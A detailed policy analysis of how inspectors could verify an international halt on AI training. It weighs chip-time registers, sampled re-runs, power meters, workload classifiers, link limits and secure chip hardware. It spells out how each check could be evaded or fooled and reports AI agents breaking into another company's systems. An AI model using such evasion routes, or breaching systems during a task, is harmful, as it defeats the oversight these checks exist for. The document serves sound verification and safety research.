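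Negotiators could therefore begin by allowing exemptions only below 10^24 FLOP, where a mistaken exemption would at most speed up approval of a run that inspectors could have allowed anyway. A developer who wanted to exceed the limit would first have to show that a smaller model could not do the job. The ban would then start as a simple compute limit, but it would delay any medical or driving system that needs a larger run.

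## Checking that permitted inference is not training

Supervised runs and exempt systems would use few chips under a halt. Most chips would run existing models for customers, which is the permitted use that costs the most to verify.

Take a data centre with 100,000 H100s, each performing 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second on MIRI's assumptions. In a year of 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the site performs

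10^5 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP is 3.2 percent of that total. If inspectors can account for 97 percent of the chips' time, the remaining 3 percent is too little for such a run. A run of 10^24 FLOP is 0.032 percent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for 99.97 percent to rule one out.

| Training limit (FLOP) | Time on the whole site | Chip-hours needed | Share of the site's year | Share inspectors must account for |
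|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 12 days | 28 million | 3.2% | 97% |
| 10^25 | 1.2 days | 2.8 million | 0.32% | 99.7% |
| 10^24 | 2.8 hours | 280,000 | 0.032% | 99.97% |
| 10^23 | 17 minutes | 28,000 | 0.0032% | 99.997% |

Small errors also add up across sites, because a developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it elsewhere. If ten such sites each leave 0.01 percent of their time unexplained, each site's gap is 3 × 10^23 FLOP a year. That is well below the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but together the gaps would be enough for three banned runs. Errors also add up over time, so a single site with this gap would pass the threshold in just over three years.

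Article VII of the earlier draft treaty lists tools that inspectors could use, including cameras, declarations of what chips are doing, re-runs of declared work, physical measurements and devices on the chips. It leaves the choice to the treaty's technical staff.

### Registers of chip time

Scher and Thiergart call the basic method compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did and when. Inspectors check the entries and add up the unexplained hours. The site passes if those hours are too few for a banned training run.

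Operators already keep job records, so a register could start soon, but ordinary downtime makes it hard to account for 99.97 percent of chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If 1 percent of the chips are idle or under repair at any time, job records leave 8.8 million chip-hours unexplained. That is less than a third of what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs, but enough for 31 runs of 10^24. Inspectors could therefore ignore idle and broken chips under the 10^26 limit, but under a halt they would need proof that those chips were not in use.

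A register of hours also doesn't show how much arithmetic a busy chip performed. To work that out, inspectors have to estimate how efficiently a declared job could have run on a known cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. If inspectors believed that inference used 50 percent of the chips' rated speed when it used 49, then 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year would be unaccounted for at the example site, enough for about 60 banned runs.

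A large training run needs many connected chips working together, so brief faults on chips scattered across a building are of little use for one. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on unexplained gaps that affect whole groups of connected chips, which would make the 99.97 percent requirement somewhat less daunting. They would still need evidence that the register is accurate.

### Re-running a sample of the work

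Inspectors can test the register by repeating some of the declared work. For each job, the operator would store the input, the output, the model and the settings. After the operator submitted these records, inspectors would choose some of the jobs at random, rerun them in a facility that both sides trust, and compare the results.

If a share f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they find at least one false record is

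1 − (1 − f)^n

This assumes that all records cover equal amounts of computing and that re-running a false record always exposes it. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP at the example site, inspectors would need to check 92 records. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, they would need to check about 9,400, which would still take little computing. If each record covers one chip-hour, a single H100 could repeat all 9,400 in just over a year.

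The facility is a greater obstacle because it would hold companies' models and customers' conversations, and each government would have to believe that the other could not steal them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. A centre that only handled samples would not need to be large.

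Honest re-runs do not always give the same answer. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. That tiny difference can change which word a language model picks next, and then everything after it. In one test in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated inferences matched the original word for word, although the model and the input were the same. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that an auditor with different hardware may therefore get a mismatch even when the provider did everything correctly.

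One solution is to check whether the differences are larger than rounding can explain. *DiFR* (2025) compares the provider's output, token by token, with what a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same random seed. In its tests, the method detected when a provider had stored a model's parameters in only 4 bits each, from at most 300 tokens of output. Its AUC was above 0.999, which means that an altered model almost always received a more suspicious score than an unaltered one. The provider does no extra computing.

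Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, aims for an exact match. He found that an auditor can reproduce the results of common inference software if the auditor knows enough about how it ran and the software avoids certain operations whose order varies. He also reproduced results from several types of NVIDIA chip by emulating them in software, so the trusted facility might not need a copy of every chip. Rounding errors are then useful evidence, because they depend on the software and hardware that produced the output.

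With cryptographic proofs, inspectors would not need to re-run the inference. The operator computes a proof that a given model produced a given output, and inspectors can check it without seeing the model's parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* applied this method to Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters. After about 5.4 hours of one-time preparation, a single inference and its proof took about 13.9 hours, including 46 seconds of verification. At that rate, one machine would take about 15 years to produce proofs for 9,400 answers, so the method is still far too slow for routine use.

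These methods have improved quickly, and re-running is probably the most mature of the technical checks. But it only confirms that the declared work took place. To show that the chips did nothing else, inspectors need an independent measurement of the total computing they did.

### How much work a power meter can confirm

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable might provide that total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They assumed a perfect, tamper-proof meter and asked how much undeclared work could still be consistent with its reading.

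The difficulty is that operations do not all use the same amount of energy. The amount depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In the experiments it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a 25-fold difference. Even when Kimpson and colleagues considered only 16-bit operations, the most expensive still used twice as much as the cheapest. The power that a chip draws without doing any declared work also varied. The energy that could pay for hidden work is therefore

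uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about the chip's overhead

Dividing this energy by the least energy a hidden operation could use gives an upper limit on the number of hidden operations. The time the chip had available to perform them sets a second limit.

Kimpson and colleagues found that inspectors who know only the power reading and the number format of the declared work cannot exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity over the measured period. The figure can exceed one because capacity is counted in the declared format, and a chip can perform more operations in a smaller format. This worst case may be impossible in practice, but an experiment showed that hidden work of at least 0.41 times capacity is possible.

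If inspectors also re-run the declared work to measure how much energy it uses, the upper limit falls to 0.34. To do this, they need to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for establishing it reliably is ready yet. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about one. If the hidden work resembles two language-model workloads that the team measured, the limit falls to 0.071, or to 0.059 with a more realistic estimate of overhead.

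Even the best of these figures is far too imprecise to verify a halt. At the example site, 5.9 percent of a year's capacity is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 180 times the 10^24 FLOP threshold in MIRI's training ban. Using only that margin, the site could reach the threshold in two days. To exclude a run of that size over a year, the margin would have to shrink by a factor of about 180, though excluding a run of 10^26 FLOP would require it to shrink by less than half. This calculation is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single A100s and have no result for a whole facility.

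### Recognising training

Inspectors can also ask what kind of work the chips are doing. Training differs physically from inference because it also has to calculate corrections to the parameters and apply them, so it takes about three times as much computing for the same amount of text.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that uses nine readings available on NVIDIA chips, such as temperature, power and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models, taking readings once a second. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training. It did not slow the chips or need access to models, code or data. Accuracy averaged about 92 percent on disguised workloads of kinds it had not been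 trained on, and was higher on groups of chips than on single chips.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent would flag about 27 million chip-hours in a year of pure inference at the example site, just under the 28 million needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Under a limit that high, inspectors could tolerate every false alarm, because even if all the flagged hours were training, they would not add up to a violation. The same hours could contain 95 runs of 10^24 FLOP, so under a halt inspectors would have to explain nearly all the flagged hours. This may be easier than the total suggests, because many false alarms probably come from the same few programs, and inspectors could explain thousands of hours at once by re-running one of them.

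The classifier depends on the readings not being falsified, but they currently come from the operator's own software. Rahman and Tajdari say that a deployed system would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, a secure channel to the inspectors and protection for the monitoring software. None of these protections is ready to deploy.

An external sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. The step that updates a model's parameters was especially easy to recognise. Deliberately disguising the work reduced accuracy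 in some cases. Inspectors would need physical access to install the probes and would probably have to stay on site continuously to guard them. Nobody has yet shown that the results carry over to other types of chip.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a third source of evidence, the chip's timing and memory behaviour, for cases where inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. This behaviour gives statistical indications of how the chip is used, which could support other checks but would not be enough to prove what it was doing.

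Classification is more useful under a halt than under a threshold regime. When most training is lawful, detecting it does not establish a violation, so inspectors still have to measure its size. A halt would let governments reserve the largest sites for inference and send all permitted training elsewhere. Any training at a reserved site would then be a violation, whatever its size. The bans on new training methods and more efficient AI chips would also help, because the classifier would not need updating for changing workloads and hardware.

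### Slow links between groups of chips

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of observing it. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the links between groups of chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a very slow connection to the outside. The group could send and receive text but could not take part efficiently in a larger training run.

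Groups of chips have to send far more data to train a model together than to run inference. Suppose each chip running inference produces 1,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes. The whole group then sends about half a megabyte a second. In training, groups have to exchange gradients, the corrections calculated for every parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 140 gigabytes. Over a link of half a megabyte a second, that would take more than three days, and a training run normally needs thousands of exchanges. If better methods cut the data a hundredfold, each exchange would still take about 45 minutes.

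Scher and Thiergart think operators could introduce such limits with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. The limits would mainly affect services that send more than text. A model that generates video, for example, might not work over such a slow link.

But the limit does not stop a group from training a model by itself. At MIRI's assumed speed, 128 H100s perform 1.27 × 10^17 FLOP a second and would reach 10^24 FLOP in 91 days. The table shows how this time changes with group size.

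| H100s per group | Groups at a site with 100,000 | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 781 | 9 days | 91 days | 25 years |
| 64 | 1,563 | 18 days | 6 months | 50 years |
| 16 | 6,250 | 73 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 8 | 12,500 | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |

Groups of 128 would be entirely adequate for a limit of 10^26 FLOP. With groups of that size, inspectors would have three months to notice a violation of MIRI's training ban, which is much longer than three hours but still short enough that other checks are needed. They would have only nine days to notice a violation of the post-training ban.

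Smaller groups would help, but they must be large enough to run existing models. The top open models, at about one terabyte, would just fit into the memory of 16 H100s, with limited room for the working data of customers' conversations. Eight H100s could run such a model only if the operator compressed it. Groups of 16 therefore seem to be about the smallest that would still let operators run the largest open models uncompressed. They would have the same two-year margin as unmonitored chips. Operators would probably serve fewer customers per chip, and inspectors would have eight times as many links to check as with groups of 128.

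*Article VII* allows other restrictions of this kind. The agency could limit a chip's computing rate or memory speed to separate inference from training, or its number formats to separate AI from other work. A cap on computing rate might slow inference relatively little, because chips generating text often spend more time fetching parameters from memory than doing arithmetic. Training keeps the arithmetic units busy. The slowdown would vary by service and would be greater for a provider that handles many requests at once.

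### Reinforcement learning

The distinction between inference and training is least clear in reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing.

Under MIRI's agreement, the attempts presumably count towards the limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. But inspectors who look for the physical signs of training would see only part of the run. If nine-tenths of the computing in a run at that limit goes into attempts, only 10^22 FLOP goes into changing the parameters. The example site could do that much computing in less than two minutes.

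The limit matters because reinforcement learning has produced large improvements without a new pre-training run. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 largely by applying reinforcement learning to V3. The difference between MIRI's estimates for the two models suggests that the extra training took several times the proposed limit, although both figures are rounded.

For this kind of training, the best evidence may be the model's parameters. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of every model that a site may run and check periodically that it has not changed. Re-running samples would also reveal changes, since a model with altered parameters gives different answers. *DiFR* suggests that even fairly subtle alterations are detectable. These checks are easier under a halt, when the list of permitted models would rarely grow, than under a threshold regime, when companies release new versions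 all the time. They cover only declared models, so inspectors would still need accurate accounts of the remaining chip time.

### Secure processors on the chips

A more ambitious approach, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it may communicate with. A protective enclosure would disable the chip if anyone tried to tamper with it. Inspectors could then verify a job without seeing the company's code or data.

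Each government would have to trust that the processor contains no back door. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe several ways to establish that trust in *Part III* of a series on FlexHEGs. Countries could review an existing open design or develop a new one together. Alternatively, each bloc could make its own processor, and every chip would carry both. If the two processors disagreed, the chip would lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might, for instance, raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

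Inspectors would also have to supervise production. The proposal includes guards and cameras in factories, independent tests of every processor and random allocation of finished devices to customers. Inspectors would closely examine a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, this sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them.

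That protection weakens quickly as the training limit falls. To perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, a violator would need about 3,200 compromised H100s, and a sample of one in a thousand devices would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. For 10^24 FLOP, the violator would need only 32, and the chance falls to 3 percent. Inspectors would have to examine about 9 percent of all devices to raise it to 95 percent. About three chips would be enough to break the post-training limit. Aarne and Petrie recognise that breaking rules on large-scale development takes many compromised chips, but breaking rules on fine-tuning may take only a few. Sampling would be one of several safeguards, and under a halt inspectors would have to rely mostly on the others.

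Estimates of when such devices could be ready vary widely. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that could withstand a capable state to need two to five years of development, though weaker ones might take only months. They rely on an earlier estimate and had seen no significant progress in the year after it. Once a mechanism exists, they think retrofitting could take one to two years if governments already know where the chips are. Among the experts whose views the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports, the most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought hardware verification between rival states was impossible.

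Simpler devices might be ready sooner. The Board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering and report their measurements remotely. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which would record the data chips exchange so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing hardware, but the strongest would require operators to replace equipment around the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could circumvent both on-chip and external devices until research advances substantially.

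### Chips that can only run models

The hardwired pause would avoid much of this monitoring by limiting factories to inference-only chips. Inspectors would examine the chip's design and confirm that factories made nothing else. They would not need to track what each chip did every hour, and companies could keep their customers' data private.

How much this would achieve depends on the design. If the chip's circuits contained the parameters of one model, its owner could not retrain that model on it and would have to buy new chips to use a different one. A chip that can load any parameters would be more useful commercially, but it could also generate the attempts that reinforcement learning trains on. Other hardware would still have to adjust the parameters, so inspectors would need to keep watching the remaining general-purpose chips.

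The main limitation of inference-only chips is that introducing them does nothing to restrict the millions of general-purpose chips that already exist. Inference-only chips could replace these as they wear out, if no new general-purpose chips entered service. Until then, governments would need another way to supervise the old ones. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies whose development must start early.

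### Running the chips before the tools are ready

Most published work on verification addresses larger violations. Running 2,000 H100s for two months, a modest example of the computing that Baker and colleagues' system is meant to cover, comes to about 10^25 FLOP. That is ten times the threshold for MIRI's ban and a hundred times its post-training limit. The system might also detect some smaller violations, but Baker and colleagues do not claim that it would.

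Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who live near a data centre can lock network cabinets, watch the cabling, seal unused racks and question staff. Scher and colleagues also expect inspectors to at first have continuous access to the chips.

The treaty body would need about 17 staff, each working 40 hours a week, to keep two American and two Chinese inspectors at a site around the clock. Supervising the world's roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts this way would take about 8,500 staff, some 30 times the number needed to review 3,000 training runs a year. Most of those data centres do little AI work, so the number needed could be considerably lower, especially if states moved their AI chips into fewer buildings.

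Four people in a building with 100,000 chips could enforce slow links between groups of 16 chips more easily than they could identify three hours of training in a year of inference. A government that wanted to keep inference running from the first day would therefore do best to start with link limits, fixed lists of models and random re-runs, and relax the link limits once better devices were available. Where even these measures were impossible, such as at secret military facilities, the chips would have to stay off.

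## When running existing models is itself a risk

Link limits, fixed lists of models and re-runs can show that a data centre only runs models that existed before the halt. That is enough as long as those models can do little to help create the systems the halt forbids. Scher and colleagues assumed this was true of the models of August 2025, but they describe two ways it could be false of later models. A model might be able to cause a catastrophe directly, or it might do so much AI research that it finds training methods needing far less computing. In either case, governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means.

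AI research done by AI would especially weaken the permitted-compute floor. If AI help doubled the pace of secret research, the allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would go out of date twice as fast. The research ban would also be harder to enforce, because it relies on interviews, employment records and whistleblowers. A secret project could hand much of its work to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and would then need fewer people who might expose it.

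A model can also become more capable without further training. Scher and colleagues see reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series, which do better with extra inference, as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs. The FLOP limits on training do not restrict gains from extra inference.

### How much AI research models now do

Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The term comes from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human. "Leads" is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. AI either led or collaborated with humans in more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

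The growth was fast, starting from less than 1 percent in February according to Mint, or 1 percent in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure is Anthropic's estimate of its own work, based on internal records such as Slack messages and ratings made by its own models. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20 percent of their work. That is a stricter standard than AL4, so the two results do not form a trend.

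OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified assignments from human researchers, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. Over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks by OpenAI's agents that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities.

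By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work researchers hand over to agents and gives little indication of how many researchers the agents could replace.

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. Suppose the work that Claude leads once took 26 percent of Anthropic's research time and now takes none. The whole process would then be

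1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the overall pace, AI would have to make 90 percent of the work 2.25 times as fast while the rest stayed the same. The remaining human steps matter more and more as the others speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

That fits Anthropic's finding that its progress has shown no sustained twofold acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also find only weak feedback loops between better models and faster research. And agents seem much better at carrying out research than at judging it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and could do nearly all of the test fifteen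 months later. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended research questions from two unpublished papers in July 2026, the original authors rejected both results. That is only two cases, but they involve the kind of work a secret project would need most.

The absence of a doubling is only limited reassurance. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Among other problems, METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

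A halt also changes what counts as a large effect. In a race already under way, an assistant that raises a leading company's output by a third makes a modest difference. Under a halt, lawful research into stronger general models has stopped, so the relevant measure is how much more a small secret group could do with agents than without them.

Such a group would still need to test its ideas. Sixteen H100s can run a 10^20 FLOP experiment in less than two hours, or about 5,000 a year, each far below the level where supervision begins. Agents would be well suited to writing the code and monitoring the runs. The main reason to think that agents on small clusters would make limited progress is that the largest past advances needed much more computing to develop and validate. The assumption of August 2025 therefore probably still holds for a group with few chips, but it has become doubtful for a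 state that can run thousands of agents on the best closed-weight models.

### Models that can attack computers

The evidence of direct danger is stronger for cyberattacks than for research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. On August 7, the company found preliminary signs that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches that level if it can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments and confirmed the classification on September 1.

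Someone could use a model that is good at hacking to steal the weights of other models or to falsify the readings of monitoring devices. This threatens the agreement, even though hacking ability does not by itself produce a superintelligence. Under MIRI's draft, Astra would be an existing model that people may run at any scale.

### What an inspector would have to find out

If inference can be dangerous, inspectors have to know what people are using a model for. They cannot learn this from power meters or network limits, because a chip runs the same model and sends out the same kind of text whether the user is designing a new training method or filing a tax return. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They warn that the second task might become impossible if capabilities keep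 advancing.

The agreement may still restrict running existing models. Its research ban applies to prohibited research by any entity in a country, which presumably includes research done by a company's AI agents. The rule that operators must power off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify might also apply, because it covers all prohibited activities and gives large-scale training only as an example. Once a popular model could do prohibited research, every data centre serving it would, on a strict reading, have to shut down until inspectors could rule out that use. Negotiators would have to say whether they intended this.

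To rule out the use of existing models for secret AI research, a person or an automated system has to read what users write. The purpose may still be unclear, since a request to speed up matrix multiplication could come from a weather forecaster or from a secret AI project. Sampling would help less here than it does with false chip records. If a project used 100 agents on a service with ten million sessions running at once, inspectors would have to read about 300,000 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one of the project's, and they might not recognise it.

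Both MIRI drafts are meant to limit what inspectors learn. A footnote to the earlier one, on the website for If Anyone Builds It, says inspectors should get the information they need without access to military secrets or sensitive user data. That is feasible when they are checking whether chips are training a model, but nearly impossible when they are checking what users ask. The amended agreement increases the risk to privacy because it lists "monitoring data" among the information that the technical body must pass to the United States and China. If that included flagged conversations, a German engineer's questions about her employer's software could reach both governments.

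Armed forces would object more strongly than companies to monitoring of how they use models. The agreement allows sensitive sites to rely more on automated checks and less on visits by foreign inspectors. That could work for detecting training, but no military would let a rival's software read its analysts' questions.

Classifying models by capability would be less intrusive than classifying how people use them. Testers could measure how well each existing model does AI research and cyberattacks, and the agreement could let weak models run anywhere while restricting strong ones to sites with usage monitoring. A military data centre could then avoid monitoring only by running a weak model, whose fingerprint inspectors could check without reading any conversations. The approach depends on good tests, and on testers noticing if someone finds a way to get much more out of a model rated weak.

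### Options for controlling inference

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the technical readiness of many measures. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists. The table lists their grades for the measures most relevant to inference. The last column covers the case where a model's weights are already public.

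| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | Would it control a public model on private chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated auditors that look for prohibited AI development | Low | No |
| Security for model weights | Medium | No |
| Access for a limited set of users | High | No |
| Rules in a model's specification against AI research | High | Only until somebody retrains it |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low | No, unless built in before release |
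| Limits on releasing weights | High | No, but they prevent further releases |

Companies that sell access to models can monitor use themselves, and many already try to detect customers seeking help with biological weapons. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents suggests how extensive such monitoring could be. In August, about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

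Judging by those numbers, cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. If a person spent ten minutes on each blocked action, 22 full-time reviewers could handle them all. But Anthropic was monitoring agents that its own staff had set to work, and it had good reason to want the monitor to succeed. Under a halt, the company or its government might be the one breaking the rules. Foreign inspectors would need to confirm that the monitor covers all the chips and has not been set to ignore certain accounts. They could be stationed inside the company, much as Anthropic plans to station outside evaluators. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that these evaluators will get access to systems and data comparable to what employees have.

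Usage monitoring only works if the weights stay where the monitors are. States could therefore confine the strongest models to a few secured sites and let customers use them over the internet. The coalition could then also cut off countries outside the agreement, an option Scher and colleagues mention. Slow network links would make the weights harder to steal. At half a megabyte a second, the rate that sufficed for a group of 128 chips serving text, copying one terabyte of weights would take 23 days. A thief who could use the links of all 781 groups at a site with 100,000 chips would need about 43 minutes, so guards would have to monitor the site's total traffic as well.

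Weight security protects against thieves and foreign spies but does little against the host country's government, which can order the operator to run whatever it likes. Only a continuous foreign presence at the site would address that, and each site would need its own team.

Developers could also train models to refuse prohibited research. This measure has a high readiness grade because the rule is easy to write, but making a model follow it is harder. Scher and colleagues note that users can still fairly easily craft inputs that get around developers' restrictions. A broad refusal would also obstruct safety research, which used about 12 percent of the computing for Anthropic's AI-driven research in a sample week in July. A narrower refusal would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which is hard even for the people doing the work. The Business Times reports that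 when computing served both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work.

Providers could cap each customer's inference volume without reading what customers send to the model or what it replies. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices that outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. A cap of $20 a day would not affect most people who chat with a model, but it would limit someone secretly doing AI research to a thirtieth of that median. The researcher could get around the cap by opening thirty accounts, so providers would have to check customers' identities. The cap would also affect ordinary programmers. Anthropic's coding tool alone accounts for 4.5 percent of public code changes on GitHub, a site where developers share software.

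Without some cap, a halt might greatly increase inference. In Gan's scenario, moving a laboratory's research computing to serving customers would more than double its capacity for running models. Computing can move readily between uses. In August, in the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59 percent, and work on other models made up for about 85 percent of the decline. Under a halt, idle training chips could run a very large number of agents, and a cap on each site's total inference would at least limit that number.

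### Why public weights escape

An open-weight model has no provider to monitor its users or cap their use. Anyone with a copy can also train away its refusals, usually with far less computing than the post-training limit allows. Barnett and colleagues know of no working method to prevent this.

The largest open models just fit on 16 H100s, which MIRI would leave unmonitored. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second and each agent generated 50, those chips could run about 320 agents at once. The real number would probably be lower, because such a model leaves little memory for the agents' working data. It also leaves no room for training, so a group using them would have to alternate between running agents and testing the agents' ideas, use a smaller model, or obtain more chips. These limits would constrain a small group but would not stop a government with several hidden clusters.

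The danger of running existing models depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best closed model's lead at 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. If that refers to Arena ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers, the gap is about 48 points, and voters would prefer the closed model about 57 percent of the time. These votes are a poor guide to research ability, where the gap could be larger.

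The lead also seems short when measured in time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so an ability found only in closed American models today could be available to anyone within a year or so.

A halt would largely stop open models from catching up with Astra, since nobody could lawfully train one to match it. The halt would also have to forbid the release of existing closed weights. Otherwise, one leak or one defiant company could permanently undo it.

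### Why the starting date matters

If a halt had begun in August 2025, governments could have let people run every existing model and checked only for training. Models have become more capable since then. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. OpenAI's o3 scored about 10 points higher than o1-mini, which was released seven months earlier. At that 14-point rate, each year of delay improves the best model people could lawfully run on the first day of a halt by more than the difference between o1-mini and o3.

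A halt that began in late 2026 would probably need two sets of rules. Most models, including the open ones, could keep running as MIRI proposed. Astra and the strongest versions of Claude would run only at a few secured sites with usage monitoring, which is still possible because few enough parties hold their weights. Customers would keep their services but lose some privacy.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it admits it does not know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If OpenAI meets its target and open models follow within a year, anyone with 16 H100s could have a capable research team by early 2029. A halt that started then would have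 to restrict inference, small chip holdings, or both. Governments would have to find and monitor clusters small enough to fit in an office, or accept that research would continue on them.

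## Whether a complete shutdown would be easier to verify

Governments that have to restrict inference and small chip holdings as well as training might ask why any AI chips should keep running. A complete shutdown would spare inspectors most of the work at the data centres they know about. It would help much less with chips they don't know about, and it would give owners a stronger reason to hide chips.

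Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which parts of enforcement fail first as a compute limit falls. They expect governments to keep control of known and newly made chips even under a low limit, but not to find all the hidden ones. They are confident about known chips because, if monitoring leaves doubts, someone can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. Cutting the power is itself a shutdown, so a government that relies on it must be willing to lose the services those chips provide.

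The table compares a complete shutdown and a near-total halt like MIRI's with a regime that regulates training above 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows how the permitted-compute floor affects each problem of the threshold regime.

| Task | Complete shutdown | Near-total halt with a floor | Threshold near 10^26 FLOP | Effect of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden chips | Find all but a trivial number | Find sets of more than 16 | Find large clusters, since even 1,600 chips need two years to reach the line | Worsens it, because much smaller sets can break the limit |
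| Checking declared sites | Confirm that the chips have no power | Account for nearly all chip time | Account for about 97 percent at a site with 100,000 chips | Worsens it, because a banned run can take hours instead of days |
| Telling training from inference | Unnecessary | Treat any training at an inference-only site as a violation | Measure the size of training, most of which is lawful | Eases it, because recognising training is enough |
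| Supervising small runs | Unnecessary, since none are lawful | Approve each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Ignore them | Worsens it, because a new duty appears |
| Judging exemptions | Decide on a few emergency uses | Decide which systems are narrow | Decide which models are general-purpose | Worsens it, because a mistake can permit a run far above the ban |
| Precision of measurement | Tell on from off | Make a rough count of each declared run | Make a careful count of runs near the line | Eases it, because the ban includes a wide buffer |
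| Updating limits | Lower the trivial number if methods improve | Lower all limits, with little room left | Lower the threshold, with more room | Preserves it if the research ban holds, and otherwise worsens it |

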